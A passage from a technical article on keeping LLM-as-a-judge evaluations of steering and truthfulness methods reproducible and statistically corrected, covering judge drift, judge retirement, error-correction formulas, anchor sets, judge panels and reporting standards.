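A judge can also lose accuracy without any update, as Singh and colleagues found when their fine-tuned judges scored newer models' answers. In their mathematics experiment, they made nine judges from three base models and three training methods. They trained the judges on answers from older models, which solved 17–26% of the problems at the first attempt, and tested them on answers from newer models, which solved 42–50%.

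All nine judges were less accurate on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Part of this drop could be because strong models' mistakes are harder to spot, but the mismatch between training and test answers also seems to matter. When Singh and colleagues trained judges on the newer answers instead, eight of the nine did slightly worse on the older answers than on the newer ones. They should have done better on the older answers if difficulty were the only cause.

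Training judges on newer answers improved their accuracy on those answers in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. On older answers, the retrained judges were between 3.3 points less accurate and 2.1 points more accurate than the judges they replaced. Singh and colleagues conclude that retrained judges can replace older ones with little loss. That is true of accuracy, but a retrained judge may still give different verdicts on individual answers.

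Singh and colleagues also tried continuing an old judge's training on newer answers instead of starting again. For the three judges tested, the drop on newer answers shrank from 5.5 points to 2.9, from 3.2 to 0.8 and from 1.6 to 0.4. The judges' performance fell by up to 10.2 points on unfamiliar questions.

TruthfulQA's fixed questions protect its judges from the larger of these losses but not the smaller. Judges trained on Lin and colleagues' data learned from the answers of 2021 models. Replacing Curie with the much newer Llama 3 as the base model updated the judge's general knowledge but not the answers it was trained on.

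### Three kinds of reproduction

Someone who reports that a judged result reproduces may mean that the judge gave the stored outputs the same scores again, that newly generated outputs got the same scores, or that the conclusion held. Retiring the judge affects these three kinds of reproduction very differently.

| What stays the same | What a researcher needs | ITI | AxBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on stored outputs | The outputs and the original judge | Impossible since January 2024 | Possible until 14 January 2027 |
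| Scores on regenerated outputs | The original model, settings and judge | Impossible since January 2024 | Possible until 14 January 2027 |
| The conclusion | A valid judge or human raters | Possible | Possible |

Rescoring stored outputs tests only the judge. For AxBench, the rough calculation above suggests that a method's new average should usually fall within about 0.02 of its old value. A much larger change would point to drift or to an undocumented difference in the prompt. The test is cheap, but it is possible only if someone kept the outputs, because a table of averages can't be rescored.

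Regenerating the outputs tests the whole procedure. For ITI, the answers should be easy to recover, because Li and colleagues always took the model's most probable token and LLaMA's weights still exist. Only the judge's verdicts are lost. Li and colleagues also measured how far ITI moved the model's predictions from the original ones, using cross-entropy and Kullback–Leibler divergence, two standard measures computed directly from the probabilities. Other groups can still reproduce those figures and the multiple-choice results, because neither required a judge.

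AxBench is harder to regenerate because it also uses the judge to choose each concept's steering factor. The average used for that choice could move by about 0.26 between runs, so a rerun will sometimes select a different factor and produce different text. Wu and colleagues have released their datasets, so the existing 500 concepts remain usable, but anyone who adds a concept after 14 January will need a different model to write its examples and score the results.

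Researchers can sometimes confirm a paper's conclusion after losing access to its judge model. *Retrieval-augmented Decoding for Improving Truthfulness in Open-ended Generation* (2025) scored several methods on TruthfulQA with two judges, which ranked them almost identically (Spearman correlation of about 0.96) and both put the paper's own method first. Someone without access to one of those judges could still confirm the ranking with the other, though not the exact percentages.

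Whether a conclusion holds under a new judge also depends on how much it claims. The claim that ITI makes Alpaca more truthful holds if the new judge finds any positive difference. To conclude that ITI doubles Alpaca's truthfulness, the new judge must also be about as strict as the old one, because a more lenient judge would raise the starting score and shrink the ratio. If a new judge found a much smaller gain, readers could not tell from that result whether GPT-judge had been too generous or the new judge was missing something. People could settle this by rating a sample of the original answers produced with and without ITI.

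## How can judged results be kept repeatable and corrected for error?

Researchers can use human ratings of a sample to decide which of two judges to believe, and also to correct a judge's scores on the outputs that no one rated by hand.

### Correcting yes-or-no verdicts

Let q be the share of outputs that a judge marks "yes". To recover p, the share that really have the property, a researcher needs the judge's hit rate s and false-positive rate f. An intervention can change both rates, so the researcher has to estimate them separately for altered and unaltered text:

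1. Draw a random sample of outputs from each condition.
2. Have people label the samples without seeing the judge's verdicts.
3. Among the texts that people say have the property, find the share the judge marked "yes". This is s. The same share among the other texts is f.
4. Calculate p = (q − f) / (s − f).

In the earlier example, hedged wording raised a model's judged truthfulness by five points without making the model more truthful, and the formula removes that false gain.

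| | q | s | f | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50 |
| Altered | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.50 |

A researcher who measured the error rates only on unaltered text and used them for both conditions would get 0.45 / 0.80, or 0.56, for the altered text. The correction would increase the false gain from five points to six.

The formula is much older than language-model judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* traces it to Rogan and Gladen, who used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Its main cost is precision, because s and f come from a small sample. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

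[q(1 − q)/n + p²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/m₀] / (s − f)²

where n is the number of judged outputs, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labelled texts with and without the property. Suppose the judge scores 10,000 outputs in each condition and people label 100 texts of each kind in each condition, 400 in all. With the rates in the table, the corrected difference has a 95% margin of error of about ±9 points. The raw difference had a margin of only ±1.4 points, but around the wrong value. Reducing the corrected margin to ±5 points would take roughly 1,400 labels.

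With so many labels, a researcher might do better to ignore the judge and average the human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* works out when that is true. Even with unlimited verdicts from a judge that is right on 90% of successes and 90% of failures, the corrected estimate is more precise than the human labels alone only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. If the judge is right on less than about 85% of each, this correction never helps. Unaltered text rarely contains an unrelated concept, so the true rate for the unaltered outputs in a steering study will often be too low for the correction to help.

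The correction divides by the difference between s and f, so it becomes unstable when they are close. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives an example with known answers. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, and the confidence interval excluded zero. With separate error rates for each model, the estimate was close to zero, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (s − f was 0.09), so its verdicts contained little information for any formula to use.

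With too few labels, the correction can also produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labelled examples of one kind for a film catalogue, and the corrected rates were negative in three of four cases. The paper reported the raw rates as its main result.

### Correcting graded scores

For scores such as AxBench's 0 to 2, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, provide a simpler correction that works with any source of predictions:

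corrected average = judge's average on all outputs + average of (human − judge) on the labelled outputs

If a judge gives 1,000 outputs an average score of 1.40, and people rate a random 100 of them an average of 0.21 points lower than the judge did, the corrected average is 1.40 − 0.21 = 1.19.

The 95% margin of error has one part for each sample:

±1.96 √(σ_d²/n + σ_j²/N)

Here n is the number of labelled outputs, N is the number of judged outputs, σ_d is the standard deviation of the gaps between human and judge scores, and σ_j is the standard deviation of the judge's scores. If n is 100, N is 1,000, σ_d is 0.5 and σ_j is 0.7, the margin is ±0.11. It would appear to be ±0.04 if calculated from the judge's scores alone, while 100 human ratings with the same spread as the judge's would give ±0.14. The judge therefore narrows the margin, but most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the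 small labelled sample. Judging 100,000 outputs instead of 1,000 would reduce the margin only to ±0.10. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) proves a similar limit for rankings, where more judge comparisons cannot remove the uncertainty in the human scale.

In a steering study, the researcher corrects the altered and unaltered averages separately and then subtracts. With 100 labels in each condition, the margin on the difference would be about ±0.15, which is narrow enough to check AxBench's large gaps but far too wide to check HyperSteer's 0.014 lead over prompting. If the human–judge gaps varied as much as in this example, reducing the margin to ±0.014 would take about 9,800 labelled outputs from each method, even with unlimited judge scores. For AxBench's overall score, people must also give each labelled response all three ratings,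 because the correction uses the gap between the human and judge harmonic means for each response.

The labelled outputs must be a random sample of the judged ones. If researchers deliberately include extra broken texts, as a good check of agreement requires, they must weight the gaps between the labels and the judge's scores so that broken texts count only in proportion to their share of all judged outputs. Researchers must also keep the labelled outputs out of any work on the judge's prompt. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that even informally adjusting the prompt after looking at disagreements makes the judge's error on those texts look too small.

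Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight, λ, that reflects how useful the judge is:

corrected average = human average + λ × (judge's average on all outputs − judge's average on labelled outputs)

The result is the human average when the weight λ is 0 and the original correction when it is 1. The data determine λ, so a useless judge does little harm. In the biology example, this method correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 still missed the true lead of 4.8.

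Later work has extended the method to other uses of judges. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) applies it to rankings in which earlier human votes influence which models people compare next. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) adjusts individual verdicts as well as averages. With between 20 and 320 human labels, the adjusted verdicts were consistently better than the raw ones, although ordinary logistic regression also improved on the raw verdicts.

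### How many labels, and how good a judge?

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition and treats 15 as the minimum. The benefit of adding a judge can be expressed as an effective number of human labels:

n_eff = n / (1 − r²(1 − n/N))

where r is the correlation between judge and human scores. AxBench's judge had a correlation of 0.58 with people. If that held within each condition, 100 human labels and 1,000 judge scores would be worth about 143 human labels. Even unlimited judge scores would raise this only to about 151. Arawjo suggests aiming for an r² of at least 0.4 and abandoning a judge below 0.2. AxBench's r² of 0.34 falls between the two.

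Arawjo's simulations show that it is unsafe to skip the correction, as some researchers do, when a judge agrees well with people. When the simulated judges were biased, significance tests on their uncorrected graded scores produced the most false positives at agreement levels of about 0.80 to 0.90. This is probably because even a small bias becomes statistically significant when a judge makes little random error. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher kappas reduced the risk, but in one setting the false-positive rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

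Bias can also hide a real effect. In another of Arawjo's simulations, a plainer writing style improved feedback by 1.5 points on a 25-point scale but also shortened it. The judge was biased towards longer feedback and scored the plainer version 0.08 points lower, even though its scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.83 with human ratings.

The formula can also understate uncertainty when the labelled sample is small. If the judge and the human agree on all 30 labelled texts, it adds no uncertainty for the judge's errors. Arawjo suggests adding two artificial texts per condition, one with a small positive error and one with a small negative error, and disclosing the addition.

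### Keeping the judge and its records

A corrected score is less biased, but repeating the scoring requires the judge and the texts. The safest choice is a judge with downloadable weights. The researcher records the exact revision of the weights, the software version, the decoding settings and the random seeds, and saves every output and the full judge prompts and replies. Zhang and Yang did much of this by fixing each open judge to one revision, giving each call its own seed, and releasing 14,882 judge calls.

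AxBench's 70,000 responses for one method at one layer would cost little to store, since they would take up at most about 36 megabytes, assuming four characters per token. Running the judge costs more, because AxBench requires 210,000 ratings for those responses and a large open model needs expensive hardware.

The judges' replies are worth keeping as well as the scores, because the software that extracts a rating from each reply can get it wrong. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts for up to three rounds. Accuracy rose by about 30 points between the first round and the last when the smallest Qwen judge was paired with a stronger one. But the program recorded answer A whenever it couldn't read a first-round reply, and it saved neither the replies nor a record of which ones it couldn't read. As a result, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the debate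 rather than from how the program handled unreadable replies.

A judge with fixed weights may still score the same output differently each time. Zhang and Yang ran their judges at a temperature of 0.6, and repeated scoring with the same version gave weighted kappas of 0.86 to 0.93. A temperature of zero would reduce this variation but might not remove it. Anyone can recompute the published averages exactly from stored replies, even if the judge no longer runs.

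A preserved judge also keeps its biases, and Singh and colleagues found that a fine-tuned judge can become less accurate on answers from newer models. It is therefore most useful for comparing new results with old ones, and a study of newer models should add a current judge or human ratings.

### Anchor sets

Researchers outside the provider can't keep a copy of a closed judge, but they can record its scores on a fixed set of texts before the provider retires it. Scoring the same texts with a new judge then shows how the two scales are related. For AxBench's judge, researchers have to record the scores by 14 January 2027.

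Li has the current judge rescore an anchor set of human-labelled texts at regular intervals. The texts and labels stay the same, so a lasting shift in the scores can come only from the judge. In Li's tests, these checks detected a silent change of judge version in all 60 runs. Repeated checks need a suitable statistical method, because an ordinary significance test, rerun after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. A research team that switches judges once can avoid this problem by making a single planned comparison.

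To convert old scores to the new scale, the researcher groups the anchor texts by their old rating and averages the new ratings in each group. The example below uses invented figures.

| Old rating | Average new rating on the anchor set | Share of the study's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 30% |
| 2 | 1.7 | 50% |

The old average is 1.30. On the new scale it becomes 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.7 = 1.05. This calculation needs the share of outputs at each rating, so it can't be done for a paper that publishes only averages.

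Altered and unaltered outputs need separate conversion tables, because the new judge may treat their styles differently. A table can also fail if the study's texts differ in quality from the anchor texts. If most anchor texts are good, an old rating of 2 was usually deserved, but in a study of mostly bad texts, more of the 2s will be mistakes that the new judge may not repeat. The anchor texts should therefore come from the study itself and cover every steering factor.

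Zhang and Yang's results show how much the choice of anchors matters. When Gemma 4 replaced Gemma 3 as the judge, scores became stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on a set that included research proposals constructed to be good or bad. On a broader collection, the change was 0.11 standard deviations, and the interval included zero.

Zhang and Yang propose a check that uses about 200 judge calls to decide what to do with a new judge. They advise against using the judge if it gives nearly every text the same score. If it reorders the texts more than repeated runs of one version do, they recommend rescoring the study's outputs. They recommend converting old scores only if the whole scale has moved and the order is intact. In the version changes they studied, a single conversion for all texts could correct the average but accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how individual scores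 changed. They set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, although the check later gave the expected diagnosis for two other pairs of judges. Nobody has tested it on steered text.

An anchor set stays useful for much longer if it has human labels. The researcher can run any new judge on the labelled texts, estimate its errors and correct its scores without converting them to the old judge's scale. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that changing the judge requires no new human labels. A new intervention still requires labels for its own outputs.

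### Panels of judges

A researcher can also average the scores of several judges, preferably from different model families. If the judges' errors are equally large, averaging divides the typical error by the square root of the effective number of independent votes. Three judges with independent errors reduce the typical error by 42%. With a correlation of 0.7, the reduction is only 11%, and even an unlimited number of judges would reduce it by only 16%. Judges from different families often make the same mistakes, so using three judges can triple the cost but reduce the error very little. Yang and colleagues found that formulas assuming independence mispredicted the accuracy of repeated votes from one judge by a median of about eight or nine percentage points. Including the measured correlation reduced this to less than one point. Researchers can estimate the correlation from a small labelled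 sample before paying for a panel.

Averaging several judges' scores does not remove a bias they all share. Arawjo describes a case in which researchers combined several judges and checked them against two human raters, yet found a highly significant effect that did not exist.

A panel is more useful for revealing disagreement, as when two judges differed by more than 20 points on the effect of TRACE-LD. To show such disagreement, researchers need to publish each judge's scores as well as the average. Separate scores also help when a judge model is retired, because the average of the remaining judges is on a different scale from the original panel's.

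### Measures that need no judge

A fixed program gives the same scores whenever anyone runs it on the stored outputs. For a steering study, useful scores include answer length, the share of repeated words, and accuracy on questions with known answers. These take little compute, although running a large test at every steering factor can be slow. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* ran its less compute-intensive tests on all 500 concepts but limited the more intensive ones, such as mathematics, to 50.

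These measures work best when researchers choose them in advance and report them for both conditions. If the judge's scores show no loss of fluency but the share of distinct words falls sharply, someone should read a sample of the outputs. Sun's checklist in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* also includes reporting separate results for answers of similar length and for answers that are not refusals.

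A fixed measure can still be wrong in the same way every time. For example, a low share of distinct words is normal in a list or a song. For most of AxBench's concepts, no program can determine whether the text expresses them, so these measures can support a concept judge but not replace it.

### Should the judge be open or closed?

The argument for a closed judge is that the strongest models may agree better with people. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* compared seven judges with users' votes on chatbot answers. Stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to the point where corrected verdicts are more precise than human labels alone, but none reached it. GPT-4.1-mini did reach it on an easier set of comparisons, so the task can matter as much as the judge. A closed judge can still agree poorly with people, as GPT-6 Luna did with users' votes.

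If the researcher corrects the scores with human labels, using a somewhat weaker judge reduces precision only slightly. For example, if a closed judge's r² with people is 0.5 and an open judge's is 0.4, then with 100 human labels and 1,000 judged outputs, the effective sample is 182 labels for the closed judge and 156 for the open one. Having people label about 18 more outputs would make up the difference, and the open judge would still be available in five years.

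This argument fails if the open judge can hardly separate success from failure on altered text, or if the study has no human labels. Accuracy then matters more than permanence, because repeating a badly wrong score has little value. A researcher with the budget for both judges could score everything with the open judge and use the closed judge on a random sample that people also label. The sample would show where the open judge is wrong, and it could serve as an anchor set when the provider retires the closed judge.

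### What LLJ Cards ask authors to report

None of these remedies helps readers if researchers don't report what they did. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, September 2026) proposes five reporting forms with a total of 45 questions. "LLJ" stands for a language model used as a judge.

| Card | Questions | What authors report |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 9 | The application and its risks, the texts, the intended audience and the researchers' backgrounds |
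| Evaluation criteria | 9 | What they want to measure, how they define and validate it, and what the definition misses |
| Prototyping | 9 | The test texts, the models and prompts they tried, and why they stopped tuning |
| Pipeline | 10 | The judge's version, size, access date, settings and cost, the full prompt, and how replies become scores |
| Evaluation | 8 | Evidence that the scores are valid, results before averaging, limitations and possible harms |

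The pipeline card records several details whose absence makes older results hard to repeat. A version and an access date would identify the model behind an alias such as gpt-4o. Authors who use a closed judge must also say whether they offer an open alternative and whether their code is public. The prototyping card would show whether a team had tried ten judge prompts and reported only the most favourable.

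Chehbouni and colleagues based the cards on a literature review and developed them around summarisation, safety training and data labelling, so the cards don't cover some needs of steering studies. They include questions about plans for maintaining or retiring the system only for evaluations that run continually, although a one-off study can also lose access to its judge. They also include a request for results before averaging, but not specifically for the judge's accuracy on altered and unaltered text.

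Other proposals cover some of the missing information. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends reporting the judge's error rates on each model being compared, with confidence intervals. Arawjo asks researchers to report how they chose the texts for human labelling, how well the judge agreed with people in each condition, and which correction they used. Yang and colleagues want researchers to report the number of unreadable replies and the rule for handling them.

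None of the 45 questions is about whether the authors have stored the judged outputs and the judge's replies, so a steering paper could answer every question and still leave later researchers with nothing to rescore.
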